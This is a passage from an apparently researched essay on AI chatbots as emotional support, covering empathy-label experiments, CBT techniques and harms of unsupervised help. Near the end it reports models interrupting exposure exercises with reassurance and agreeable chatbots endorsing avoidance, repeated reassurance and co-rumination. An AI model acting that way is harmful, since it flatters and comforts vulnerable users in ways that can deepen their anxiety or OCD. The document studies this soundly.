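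They also claim that no current system reaches it. Part of their evidence is a comparison published in 2024, in which therapists explored problems more and asked more clarifying questions than a chatbot. That evidence is old for a claim about the models of late 2026, and they acknowledge that the checklist still needs validation.

The proposal also allows that an AI could reach the top level, because all the requirements are things a system or user does, and being human is not one of them. If a program learned to challenge people and repair the damage, Cadena and colleagues would accept a parallel with the human alliance, though Weizenbaum would not have accepted one.

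### The same words with a different label

The most direct experiments keep the words the same and change who people think wrote them. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation, then gave them a reply written by a human or an AI and labeled, sometimes falsely, as one or the other. People felt more heard when an AI wrote the reply, and also when they thought a human had. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that when the labels were accurate, the two effects cancelled out and people felt equally heard by both.

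Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, ran nine studies in which all 6,282 participants got replies written by AI. In the first, 725 people described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds after being told that either an AI or another participant was writing back. Those who believed another participant had written the reply rated it 0.34 standard deviations more empathic, which means a random person from that group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI group about 60% of the time. Across the studies, people also had more positive feelings and fewer negative ones when the reply was labeled as human. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some participants would rather wait days or weeks for a human reply than get a chatbot's immediately.

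*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the first study with a newer model and found a gap of 0.47. The label made no clear difference to whether people felt understood, but it did affect whether the writer seemed to share their feelings and care about them, as Weizenbaum would have expected.

Another set of experiments points the other way. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026), participants imagined arriving late for work, heard a recording of a rude supervisor and wrote about how they felt. They all then heard the same supportive message. Those who thought it came from an AI were less afraid of being judged, less anxious and less stressed than those who thought it came from a colleague. In a second study, attributing the support to an AI also worked better than attributing it to a stranger on a support hotline. In two later studies,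 participants had live conversations with the same chatbot, which half of them believed was a hotline worker.

| Experiment | People | What they received | Label that did better, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, Study 1a | 725 | AI reply to their own experience | Human: empathy, 0.34 |
| Zhao | 272 | AI reply to their own experience | Human: empathy, 0.47 |
| Raveendhran and Foulk, Study 1 | 600 | Recorded message after an imagined scolding | AI: anxiety, 0.57; stress, 0.37 |
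| Raveendhran and Foulk, Study 2 | 1,099 | Recorded message after an imagined scolding | AI: anxiety, 0.30; stress, 0.27 |
| Raveendhran and Foulk, Study 4 | 499 | Live chat about a bad encounter | AI: empathy compared with expectations, 0.28 |
| Raveendhran and Foulk, Study 5 | 294 | Live chat about a bad encounter | AI: perceived effectiveness, 0.33 |

Some of the conflict comes from the questions the studies asked. People expect little empathy from software, so a reply can exceed their expectations and still seem less empathic than the same words from a person. In the live chats, some people who were told their partner was human may also have suspected a bot, and Rubin and colleagues found that replies seem less empathic when people suspect AI helped write them.

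The anxiety results are harder to explain away. If being scolded tends to make people feel at fault, my best guess is that people find a human listener threatening when they have something to be judged for, and comforting otherwise.

Nobody has tested this directly. Both studies that found less anxiety date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and expectations of AI have probably changed since.

### A lower rating is not a worse recovery

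Raveendhran and Foulk also compared real helpers in their third study, in which 448 people each sent one message about a bad encounter and got one reply, from either another participant or an AI. Those who heard from the AI were again less afraid of judgement, by 0.43 standard deviations, but the groups didn't differ in anxiety, stress or negative feelings.

None of these experiments followed people for weeks or measured recovery from depression, but a rough calculation suggests how much the label might matter. If the whole correlation of .28 between therapists' empathy and outcome were causal, and held for AI too, a loss of 0.34 standard deviations in perceived empathy would worsen the outcome by about 0.1 standard deviations (0.34 × .28), or roughly half a point on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. The true effect could be larger if the absence of a person matters more over months than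 in one exchange, or if it does harm that empathy ratings don't measure.

Some people are drawn to AI support because no other person is involved. A 20-year-old man quoted in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (2025) opened up more to ChatGPT about his father's death because he didn't feel like a burden. Raveendhran and Foulk cite earlier research in which people were more willing to tell sensitive things to a virtual interviewer than to a human. But in their own third study, people used no more emotional language with the AI.

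This seriously weakens the shame argument but doesn't refute it. The man with the gambling debts may find it easier to tell a chatbot because it can't reject him, and still believe afterwards that any person would reject him. Or telling the chatbot may serve as a rehearsal, and he tells his sister the following week. Measurements taken a few minutes after one message can't distinguish between these outcomes.

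A longer trial could test this view without deceiving anyone. Researchers could give all participants six months of text support from the same model and randomly assign half of them a trained person who reads every conversation but never changes the replies. Everyone would know whether they had a reader. With about 550 people, the trial could detect the smallest difference in depression that patients would notice. If people without a reader recovered just as well, felt no lonelier and were just as likely to have told someone in their lives what they were most ashamed of, that would count heavily against the cost and shame arguments.

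## The view that techniques do the work and the relationship need only be good enough

Defenders of specific factors agree that patients need a therapist they can trust, because treatment often involves doing things they have spent years avoiding. A patient who fears contamination is unlikely to touch a public toilet door and leave his hands unwashed just because a stranger told him to. But on this view he gets better by touching the door and not washing, and once he is willing to do that, a warmer therapist would add little. A program would have to pick a suitable task, explain it and get the user to do it, but it wouldn't need to care about the user or be a real partner.

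### How three techniques work

Exposure treats fear by bringing people into contact with what they avoid. Avoidance brings quick relief, so people keep doing it and never find out whether the danger was real. For example, a man with obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) believes that germs from door handles will make his children ill, so he washes after touching one. He and his therapist list the situations that frighten him, from his own front door to a hospital toilet, and rate how distressing each would be. They start with one he can manage. He touches the handle and reports his distress every few minutes without washing. Therapists call this response prevention. If he washed, he could credit the washing with keeping his children safe. His distress usually falls, but even if it doesn't, he learns that he can bear it and that nobody gets ill. He repeats the exercise at home and then moves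 up the list.

The form of exposure depends on the fear. In interoceptive exposure, people with panic disorder deliberately bring on the sensations they fear, for example by spinning in a chair until they are dizzy. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), patients recount the traumatic memory aloud, keep their attention on it when it is most upsetting, and discuss it with the therapist afterwards.

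Exposure requires withholding the reassurance that kindness would normally prompt. A friend would tell the man that the handle is clean, which would calm him for an hour, much as washing would. A chatbot can give him the same reassurance at any hour, as often as he asks.

Behavioural activation treats depression by changing what people do. A woman who feels low stops swimming and seeing friends because everything takes effort. Her days then contain little to enjoy or be proud of, so her mood drops further and she does even less. Her therapist explains this loop and asks her to record her activities and mood. They look for activities that seem to help and plan a small one for a set time, such as ten minutes in the pool after work on Tuesday. They also discuss what might stop her and how she could reward herself. She is supposed to go whether or not she feels like it, and at the next session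 they discuss what happened.

Cognitive restructuring starts with a thought, such as a man's belief that he is about to be sacked because his manager hasn't answered his email. The therapist asks questions that lead him to examine the evidence himself, which is called Socratic questioning. She doesn't tell him he is wrong. She asks how quickly the manager usually replies and what else is happening this week. He then works out a more balanced thought, perhaps that his manager is always slow at the end of the month and would have spoken to him if something were seriously wrong.

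### Listening compared with technique in depression

If techniques produce most of therapy's benefit, patients who get only a sympathetic listener should do clearly worse than those who get other therapies. *Non-directive supportive therapy for depression* (2024) pooled 48 trials with 5,075 participants. Supportive therapy beat control groups by 0.53 standard deviations, close to the rough ceiling of 0.5 that earlier figures implied for chatbots. It did worse than other therapies by 0.21 standard deviations, or about 1.2 points on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire if scores have a standard deviation of 5.5.

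Even that gap may be an artefact, since researchers may weaken supportive therapy when they include it only as a control. In the 14 comparisons where supportive therapy was not a control, the gap was 0.05, small enough to be due to chance. The meta-analysis *The efficacy of non-directive supportive therapy for adult depression* (2012) found a gap of 0.20 that disappeared after adjustment for researchers' allegiances. *Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies of Depression in Adults with Two Meta-Analytical Approaches* (Braun, Gregor and Tran, 2013) found some disadvantage for supportive therapies at the end of treatment but none at follow-up.

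These trials provide little support for the specific-factors view of treating depression. Its defenders could reply that people who feel heard often start doing more by themselves, which is in effect behavioural activation. That may be true, but then a good listener wouldn't need to teach the technique.

Trauma may be different. *Do all psychological treatments really work the same in posttraumatic stress disorder?* criticises a meta-analysis that found no difference between therapies for PTSD. The meta-analysis used 17 comparisons, whereas another review had listed 44 from the same period, and it excluded most trials of supportive therapy. Excluding them may be reasonable when comparing established treatments with each other, but it makes the result no help in judging AI emotional support, which mostly consists of listening.

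### What the alliance does in treatment for OCD

OCD is a good test of the view because exposure with response prevention is a demanding treatment with clear tasks. *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Strappini, Socci and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 13 studies with 897 patients. In the five studies that could be pooled, a better alliance correlated with fewer symptoms after treatment at about .16, compared with .28 across therapies in general. Agreement on goals and tasks predicted the outcome (about .20), but the bond between patient and therapist did not reliably predict it.

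In three of eight studies, patients with a better alliance did their exposure tasks more thoroughly, and those who did so improved more. Once the researchers allowed for how thoroughly patients had done the tasks, the alliance no longer predicted improvement. We would expect this result if the relationship helps mainly by getting people to do the tasks.

The evidence is thin, however. Two of the three studies used overlapping groups of patients, and none had more than 37 patients. No study randomly assigned patients to do their tasks well or badly, so patients may have done them better because they were already recovering, which makes it easier to touch a door handle. The relationship also still matters, since a patient may do exposure only because his therapist will ask about it at the next session, and software is weak at that kind of accountability.

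### Taking treatments apart

Component studies test techniques more directly. Researchers either compare a full treatment with a version that lacks one part, in a dismantling study, or add a part to an existing treatment, in an additive study. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) discusses the best-known example, in which the psychologist Neil Jacobson and colleagues assigned depressed patients to one of three treatments. One group had behavioural activation alone, another also had cognitive restructuring, and the third had both plus work on deeper beliefs. The three groups did about equally well.

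The trial doesn't firmly support either of two conclusions that could be drawn from it. Some people concluded that behavioural activation is all that CBT needs, while common-factors theorists can conclude that the choice of techniques hardly matters. All three groups had behavioural activation, so the trial can't show whether behavioural activation works. With only about 50 patients in each group, it would also fail to detect the smallest difference that depressed patients notice nearly four times out of five.

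Watkins and Newbold recommend factorial trials, which switch several components on and off independently. Their trial, IMPROVE-2, randomised 767 depressed adults to different combinations of seven components in an internet program with an online therapist. About half the participants got each component, so every comparison uses the whole sample and can detect a difference of about 0.2. Chatbot developers could easily copy this design, since software delivers exactly the components it is set to deliver.

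*Dismantling cognitive-behaviour therapy for panic disorder* (Pompoli, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018) compared treatment components across 72 existing trials with 4,064 participants, assuming that the components' effects add up. Treatments with interoceptive exposure or a therapist in the room tended to do better, and those with muscle relaxation did worse. The odds of remission were 7.7 times as high with the best combination of components as with the worst, but of the two, only the best included a therapist in the room.

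The comparison of the best combination with a common form of CBT, both delivered face to face, is a fairer test of technique. The common form used breathing exercises and exposure to feared places instead of interoceptive exposure. The best combination had 2.3 times the odds of remission. If 30% of patients reached remission with the common form, about 50% would with the best combination. The uncertainty is large (95% interval 1.01 to 5.26), and choosing the best combination after seeing the results exaggerates its advantage. Exposure to feared places also added little, which counts against the view that exposure in general is the active ingredient. Still, this comparison is better evidence for specific techniques than anything in the depression trials.

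### Internet programs with no therapist

Self-guided internet therapy, usually a course of CBT lessons and exercises, is the closest precedent for AI support that sets tasks. *Efficacy of Self-guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Karyotaki et al., 2017) analyzed the original data on 3,876 participants in 13 trials. The programs reduced depressive symptoms by 0.27 standard deviations more than control conditions did, or about 1.5 points on the PHQ-9. For every eight people who used a program, about one more improved substantially than would have without it. None of the characteristics examined, including how depressed people were at the start, clearly changed the effect.

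*Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki et al., 2021) compared unguided programs with guided ones, in which a human helper keeps in touch, using data from 39 trials with 9,751 participants. Guided programs improved PHQ-9 depression scores by 0.8 points more than unguided ones at the end of treatment, but there was no clear difference after six or twelve months. Guidance added little for people who started with a score between 5 and 9, while those who started above 9 did better with it. Many people who use AI for emotional support are in the milder group, so the lack of a human helper may matter less for them than for a typical trial patient.

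*CBT treatment delivery formats for panic disorder* compares each format with usual care. Guided self-help had about the same effect as individual therapy (0.42 and 0.43 standard deviations). The estimate for unguided self-help was 0.21, too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

People have to keep working through a program for long enough to benefit. In the 2017 analysis, participants who completed more of the program improved more, though people may also carry on because they are improving. Pompoli and colleagues found that people with panic disorder were more likely to drop out of trials of self-help than of face-to-face therapy, but *CBT treatment delivery formats for panic disorder* found no significant difference in dropout between formats.

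People can benefit from these self-guided programs without anyone listening to them. That fits the finding, described earlier, that users' alliance with an unguided program had no consistent link with their results. The benefit doesn't prove that the techniques are responsible, because the programs also give users hope and a believable explanation of their problem.

### What the view predicts for chatbots

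A program that sets tasks and follows up on them should help more than one that only listens, though for depression the difference should be small. Supportive therapy's disadvantage is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.21 standard deviations, so a task-setting chatbot might lower PHQ-9 scores by 0.3 to 1.2 points more than an equally fluent one that only listens. A trial would need about 390 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and more than 6,000 in each to detect 0.05.

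The advantage should be larger for anxiety disorders, where comfort can get in the way of recovery. A kind conversation may lift someone's low mood enough that they go for a walk, but someone who fears lifts may feel better and still avoid them. Internet programs, which consist largely of tasks, do well with anxiety. *Current state of scientific evidence on Internet-based interventions* cites effect sizes of 1.31 for panic disorder, 0.92 for social phobia and 0.70 for generalised anxiety.

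We can learn little about listening from most of that evidence, though. *Internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for affective disorders, anxiety disorders and somatic conditions* reports moderate to large effects on anxiety disorders when the control group got nothing, but no significant difference from active comparators. The chatbot trials so far also seem to count against the prediction, unless the chatbots made little use of exposure. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, found a smaller effect on anxiety (0.26) than on depression (0.55).

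Researchers could test this view directly by giving people with an anxiety disorder one of two versions of the same model. One version would plan exposure tasks with them and review how each went, and the other would offer equally warm conversation for the same amount of time. If both groups did equally well, and people in the exposure group had done their tasks, the result would be strong evidence against the specific-factors view.

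### How well models carry out the techniques

The prediction depends on a chatbot being able to deliver the techniques competently. The best evidence with real users comes from Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (2026). They gave 65 students with mild to moderate distress one 30-minute session of CBT with a chatbot. A second model tracked the time and the conversation and prompted the chatbot to move from getting acquainted to understanding the problem, then to trying a technique, and finally to closing. Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which supervisors use to assess human therapists.

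The chatbot averaged 38.1 points out of 66, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in 18 earlier studies, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. It reached 40 points, the usual threshold for competence, in 30 of the 65 sessions. Against the six best human studies, the gap was 0.08 and could be due to chance. According to *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026), the chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills such as empathy and collaboration. It was weaker at finding the user's key beliefs, guiding them to their own conclusions and fitting the technique to the person. The raters knew they were scoring an AI, and the human therapists had seen different clients, often with different problems, so the comparison of totals is rough, and the contrast between general and technical skills is more informative.

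Other studies find a similar contrast. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025), Scholich, Barr and colleagues gave seven chatbots and 17 licensed therapists the same scripted messages from two fictional users. On average, the therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times and made 3 suggestions, while the chatbots asked 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions. The chatbots wrote more than three times as many words. All three techniques depend on details that only the user can supply, so a program that advises before it asks will often choose the wrong task. The woman who has stopped swimming, for example, may have stopped because she can't afford the pool. However, these chatbots dated from May 2024, and none had been built or instructed to give therapy.

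More recent work suggests that the obstacle isn't a lack of knowledge about CBT. *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models answered up to 96% of questions from CBT licensing exams correctly, but in conversation they mostly validated and reflected what the user said. When the researchers tried to guide them towards Socratic questions or other ways of seeing the problem, their behaviour shifted by only about 1%. In *TherapyGym* (2026), eight models scored highly on understanding a simulated patient and poorly on setting an agenda and homework, though the five-exchange conversations left little room for either.

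Detailed instructions help a chatbot follow a therapeutic procedure. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, wrote a prompt that took GPT-4o through seven phases of behavioural activation, with examples of good and bad dialogue. The chatbot completed every phase in all 48 sessions with simulated users, and clinicians rated its technique at an average of 4.03 on a 0–6 scale, where 3 is satisfactory. It scored 4.98 for planning activities but only 3.02 for getting users to track their activities and mood. The clinicians mainly criticised it for not judging whether plans were suitable or realistic. The simulated users were also unusually cooperative, and a real depressed teenager might have rejected its first few suggestions.

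*MyMentorLLM* (Rizzi, Grecucci and Stella, 2026) reports more favourable results. In 2,100 simulated CBT sessions, AI "trainees" scored above human levels of competence in most conditions. The patients were also simulated, so these scores can't show whether the trainees would get a reluctant person to do anything.

Models seem to have the most trouble with exposure. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 250 moments from simulated prolonged exposure for PTSD. In one, a patient is reliving a car crash and shaking. A therapist following the protocol would ask only for a distress rating, to keep the patient in the memory. One model told the patient they were safe in the room and suggested a slow breath, and another added a crisis line. Both replies sound caring, but they help the patient escape the memory the patient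 is supposed to face. Three of the models used the phrase "you are safe" in 34% to 42% of their replies.

The models did much better at cognitive restructuring. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The exposure columns cover the 175 scenarios in which the patient was very distressed but not at imminent risk, and the last column covers 146 ordinary restructuring exercises.

| Model | Exposure: acknowledges distress | Exposure: clinically appropriate | Exposure: follows the protocol | Restructuring: overall |
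|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.93 |

Three AI judges produced these scores, with no clinicians involved, and they often disagreed about what was appropriate. One judge's scores averaged 0.52 and another's 0.90, apparently because the more generous judge treated the exercise as an ordinary supportive chat. The paper also reports that performance collapses when risk is imminent, but this finding rests on six scenarios, and the paper gives Sonnet's appropriateness score for them as 0.72 in one place and 0.33 in another.

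The experiment doesn't establish the cause claimed in the title, because Suhas BN and colleagues didn't compare models with and without safety training. The tendency to soothe people could come from elsewhere, such as training on ordinary conversations where people comfort each other. Some of the behaviour they count as interference also looks sensible. In a harder version of the restructuring task, the client mentions thoughts of self-harm. Sonnet often did the exercise and then checked on the client's safety. The check lowered its score, but most supervisors would worry more about a therapist who ignored the remark.

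Exposure is also not always the right response to a traumatic memory. Someone who describes an assault to a general assistant at midnight has had no assessment and agreed no plan, and grounding may be safer. A model that supports exposure therefore has to distinguish a user doing an agreed exercise from one who is alone and overwhelmed, and a single message often doesn't contain enough information to do that.

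## The view that unsupervised support can harm in known ways

Researchers who study harm in psychotherapy have to distinguish patients who feel worse as an expected part of treatment from those who finish therapy worse off than when they started, some of whom blame the therapist. For example, a woman who spins in a chair to treat her panic attacks may sleep badly that night, and her therapist would expect that. Anyone judging a chatbot faces the same problem when a user feels worse after months of conversation.

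The table applies the main terms to one patient with panic disorder. *Side effects of the metacognitive training for depression* separates side effects, which come from treatment done correctly, from malpractice. In *How Does Therapy Harm?*, Curran, Parry and colleagues (2019) use "harm" only for lasting effects that therapy directly causes.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | Symptoms get worse during or after treatment, whatever the cause | She loses her job and has more panic attacks |
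| Side effect | Treatment done correctly has an unwanted effect | She sleeps badly after an exposure exercise |
| Malpractice | The therapist applies the treatment wrongly | He makes her do an exercise she has refused |
| Iatrogenic harm | The treatment itself causes harm | A year later she avoids lifts because of that exercise |

Symptom questionnaires don't cover everything that can go wrong in therapy. Parry, Crawford and Duggan (2016), in *Iatrogenic harm from psychological therapies*, point out that a patient can have a very bad experience of therapy, with lasting effects, while her scores stay the same or improve. She might, for example, have fewer panic attacks but come to believe that she is a burden to everyone who tries to help her.

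### What a comparison group can show

About 5% of people in therapy for depression get considerably worse, the Dutch psychologist Pim Cuijpers writes in Metapsy's *Can psychotherapy have negative effects?*. In control groups, about 13% get worse over the same period. Depression often worsens by itself, and people lose jobs and partners while they are in treatment. Without control groups, researchers would have blamed therapy for this deterioration, even though therapy had made it less common.

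Cuijpers goes further and says that the patients who got worse in therapy would probably have done so anyway. The figures don't show that, because a trial measures only the net result. Suppose 13 out of 100 people would get worse without therapy. If therapy prevents 8 of those cases and harms nobody, 5 people get worse. If it prevents 10 and harms 2 people who would otherwise have been fine, 5 still get worse.

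Researchers have suspected for decades that therapy can harm as well as help. In 1966 the psychologist Allen Bergin observed that results varied more among treated people than among untreated ones, as *Negative experiences in psychotherapy from clients' perspective* (2023) recounts. He inferred that therapy makes some people better and others worse. The wider spread could also mean that therapy helps some people a great deal and others not at all. Similarly, a good average result for AI emotional support could hide harm to a small group, such as people with OCD.

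### How often people get worse

Most researchers count people as worse only if their scores worsen by more than measurement error could plausibly explain. The threshold for this "reliable change" is 1.96 × SD × √2 × √(1 − r), where SD is the standard deviation before treatment and r is the questionnaire's reliability, meaning how closely two scores agree when the person hasn't changed. Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018), in *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, give an SD of 5.4 and a reliability of 0.84 for the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, so the threshold is about 6 points. Someone whose score rises from 12 to 17 has not reliably deteriorated by this standard, though she would probably say she feels worse.

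Cuijpers and colleagues pooled 18 depression trials in *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* (2018) and found that therapy cut the risk of deterioration by 61% compared with control groups (95% confidence interval 43% to 73%). For every 20 people treated, one fewer got worse. But in some of the trials, more than 10% of therapy patients deteriorated. Their later analysis, *The effects of psychotherapies for depression on response, remission, reliable change*, covered 228 trials by estimating rates that researchers hadn't reported.

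Karyotaki and colleagues counted deterioration in the same 13 trials of self-guided internet CBT that showed an average benefit of 0.27 for depression. The psychologist Alexander Rozental combined 29 trials of guided and unguided internet programs for anxiety, depression and some other problems, according to MDedge's *Who's best suited for Internet-based CBT?* (2017).

| Analysis | Treatment | Worse with treatment | Worse in control groups |
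|---|---|---|---|
| *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* | Therapy for depression, 18 trials | 4% (median) | Not pooled |
| *The effects of psychotherapies for depression on response, remission, reliable change* | Therapy for depression, 228 trials | 5% | 12–13% |
| Karyotaki and colleagues | Self-guided internet CBT, 13 trials | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| Rozental, in MDedge | Internet CBT, 29 trials | 5.8% | 17.4% |

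Rozental's control groups were all on waiting lists, which tend to make a treatment look better. Karyotaki and colleagues included other kinds of control, so their 9.1% is the better benchmark for AI support, most of which is also unguided. If 6% of a chatbot's users got worse over two or three months, that alone would not be evidence of harm.

The result for self-guided programs has a weakness that also matters for chatbots. More people dropped out of the programs (28%) than out of the control groups (22%), and Karyotaki and colleagues had to assume that dropouts fared about as well as similar people who stayed. The programs' advantage would disappear if about 17% of their dropouts had deteriorated while control-group dropouts did no worse than those who stayed. That is possible, since people may well quit a program because they feel worse.

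The reliable-change threshold also misses some patients who get worse. McAleavey (2022), in *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, reworked a meta-analysis of therapy for depressed children and teenagers, in which 54% of patients reliably improved and 6% reliably deteriorated. If changes in score follow a bell curve, those percentages imply an average improvement of 2.23 units and a standard deviation of 2.70, where one unit is the standard deviation of the measurement error in the changes. Removing the error leaves a standard deviation of about 2.5 for true changes (√(2.70² − 1²)). Zero change is then 0.89 standard deviations below the average improvement, which means about 19% of patients got worse. The same calculation raises the deterioration rate in the control groups from 13% to 36%.

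Some of that 19% deteriorated only trivially, so McAleavey's figure is higher than the share of patients who got seriously worse. But it shows how much the familiar 5% depends on the threshold for counting a patient as worse.

*Patient experience of negative effects of psychological treatment* (Crawford, Thana and colleagues, 2016) analysed survey answers from 14,587 patients of 184 services in England and Wales. About 5% said that treatment had left them with lasting bad effects, and another 8% weren't sure. Only 19% of the people invited gave usable answers, and patients with a grievance may have been either more or less likely than others to reply. Patients who didn't know what kind of therapy they were getting had 1.5 times the odds of reporting lasting bad effects, and most people who confide in a general AI assistant don't know what kind of support they are getting either.

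Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues (2021), in *Negative effects of psychotherapy*, asked 244 Germans who had been in therapy about 20 specific problems, and 57% blamed therapy for at least one. The most common was the return of unpleasant memories, which may be part of a treatment that works. The rate is much higher than in the other survey mainly because that survey asked only about lasting effects.

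All these rates come from the minority of researchers who looked for harm. Cuijpers and colleagues searched in 2017 and found that only 6% of trials comparing therapy for depression with a control group had reported deterioration. Parry and colleagues describe a review that found signs of harm monitoring in only 21% of 132 mental health trials. In one British study plan, the researchers justified not monitoring harm by saying there was no evidence that CBT is harmful, but there would be little such evidence if nobody recorded harm.

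### Well-meant help that did no good, or did harm

Lilienfeld (2007), in *Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm*, drew up a provisional list of potentially harmful therapies. According to the British Psychological Society's *When therapy causes harm*, the list included critical incident stress debriefing for people who have just been through a trauma, techniques for recovering supposedly lost memories, and facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the hand of a disabled person who is typing. The University of Kansas (2021) adds boot camps for badly behaved teenagers, "Scared Straight" programs that show young people the consequences of crime, and DARE, an American anti-drug program.

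The American psychologist Scott Miller rejects the idea that some methods of therapy are dangerous. He accepts that about 10% of clients end up worse, but says that no approach tested in a clinical trial has reliably raised the chance of deterioration, and that the frightening cases come from fringe treatments. The remedy he recommends is tracking clients' progress, and he sells training in it. Still, his point fits the evidence on established treatments. *Safety of psychological interventions for adult post-traumatic stress disorder* (Hoppen, Lindemann and Morina, 2022) reviewed 56 trials and found that the risk of deterioration was 79% lower with therapy than with passive control conditions such as waiting lists, and 64% lower than with active ones.

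Miller's claim is harder to reconcile with the trials of debriefing and Scared Straight. A team of Kansas psychologists re-examined the evidence behind Lilienfeld's list and found much of it ambiguous. Even so, Williams (2022), in *When Therapy Harms*, concludes that people would on average be better off with no help than with debriefing or Scared Straight. DARE had no effect on children's drug use, so its harm was in using time and money that could have gone to something better. Miller could answer that neither debriefing nor Scared Straight's prison visits are psychotherapy. That would defend therapists but not AI emotional support, most of which isn't psychotherapy either.

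Debriefing is the most instructive case because it consisted of sympathetic conversation. *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma* describes a typical session in the 1980s and 1990s. Within hours or days of a traumatic event, people met a debriefer, alone or in a group. They learned how trauma affects people, shared what had happened to them, had their reactions validated, and prepared for similar events. Anyone exposed to the event could have a session without being screened for symptoms.

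*Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* summarises a review of 11 trials of single-session debriefing. Six had neutral results and two found that debriefing made people worse. The trials with the longest follow-up were the most likely to show harm. In one of the best-known trials, Jonathan Bisson and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 133 people with burns to debriefing or no intervention. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed group had PTSD, compared with 9% of the others. The debriefed group had started with worse burns and more distress, which could explain part of the gap.

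*Revisiting the debriefing debate* looked at debriefing after trauma at work. It included four controlled studies that showed a significant benefit and one that showed significant harm, but found no consistent benefit overall. The evidence that debriefing doesn't prevent PTSD is therefore stronger than the evidence that it causes PTSD.

Most people recover from a trauma without treatment, and *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* suggests that going over the event repeatedly may interfere with that recovery. Yet prolonged exposure, a therapy that also has patients recount the trauma, appears safe. In four trials that Hoppen and colleagues cite, none of the patients who had the therapy got significantly worse, compared with 8% of those on waiting lists. But the treated patients already had PTSD, and a therapist guided them through many sessions.

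Someone who tells a chatbot about a car crash the same evening will probably get sympathy, information about trauma and an invitation to say more, which is similar to a debriefing. Judging by the debriefing trials, this won't prevent PTSD and could harm some people who would have recovered anyway. One advantage of the chatbot is that users decide when to talk and can stop whenever they like.

School programs also reach many pupils who have no mental health problem. WISE Teens was an eight-week course that taught Australian pupils skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment originally developed for people who repeatedly harm themselves. In 2023 Lauren Harvey and colleagues at the University of Sydney reported on 1,071 pupils who either took the course or had their normal lessons. Right after the course, those who had taken it reported more depression and anxiety than the others,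 and worse relationships with their parents. Most of these differences faded within months, but the relationships with parents were still worse. The course may have led contented teenagers to dwell on their feelings, or made pupils more willing to report distress they already had. Either way, designers of a chatbot for the general public can't assume that exercises that help patients are harmless for everyone.

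### How help can make people worse

Clients' accounts suggest that chatbots, which are polite and have no body, should avoid many of the harms therapists cause. *Negative experiences in psychotherapy from clients' perspective* combined 51 interview and open-ended survey studies of 1,267 clients. In 29 of them, clients felt that a therapist had belittled or rejected them, and in five they described a therapist's sexual involvement. Curran and colleagues, drawing on research and patients' testimony, describe rigid or controlling therapists whose clients felt silenced, often after an unrepaired strain in the relationship. The harms clinicians would expect from chatbots are mostly ones that even a kind helper can cause.

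**Reassurance and accommodation.** Relatives of people with OCD often get drawn into the rituals. A mother may tell her son ten times that the door is locked, or wash her hands whenever he asks. Clinicians call this accommodation, and like a ritual it brings only brief relief, so he asks again. Relatives get tired or cross, which limits how much they accommodate, and a therapist can teach them to stop. A chatbot that is always available has no such limit. This view predicts that users with OCD will feel relief after each conversation but ask more questions from week to week, and that their symptoms will worsen or their treatment will progress more slowly. A chatbot could learn to spot repeated questions and help users tolerate not knowing, although they could still seek reassurance from another app.

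The American psychologist Amanda Rose uses the term co-rumination for going over problems again and again with a friend, guessing at their causes and dwelling on bad feelings. In a study published in 2007, she and her colleagues followed 813 schoolchildren for six months. Girls who co-ruminated more tended to report better friendships by the end, but also more depression and anxiety. Boys who did so reported better friendships without the extra symptoms. The researchers didn't assign the children to co-ruminate, so something else may explain the pattern. An AI companion may allow more co-rumination than a friend, who would at some point want to talk about her own day. If the pattern holds for AI, people who spend their evenings analysing a break-up with an agreeable companion will feel closer to it as their mood gets worse.

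A chatbot can make it easier for people to avoid what they fear. A man with social anxiety who dreads lunch with his colleagues can spend the hour talking to a chatbot instead. An agreeable chatbot will tend to accept his reasons for staying away, whereas a therapist would ask what he thinks would happen if he went. This view predicts that such users will feel better on the day but go to fewer of the places they fear. People who use a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation and then have it should show the opposite.

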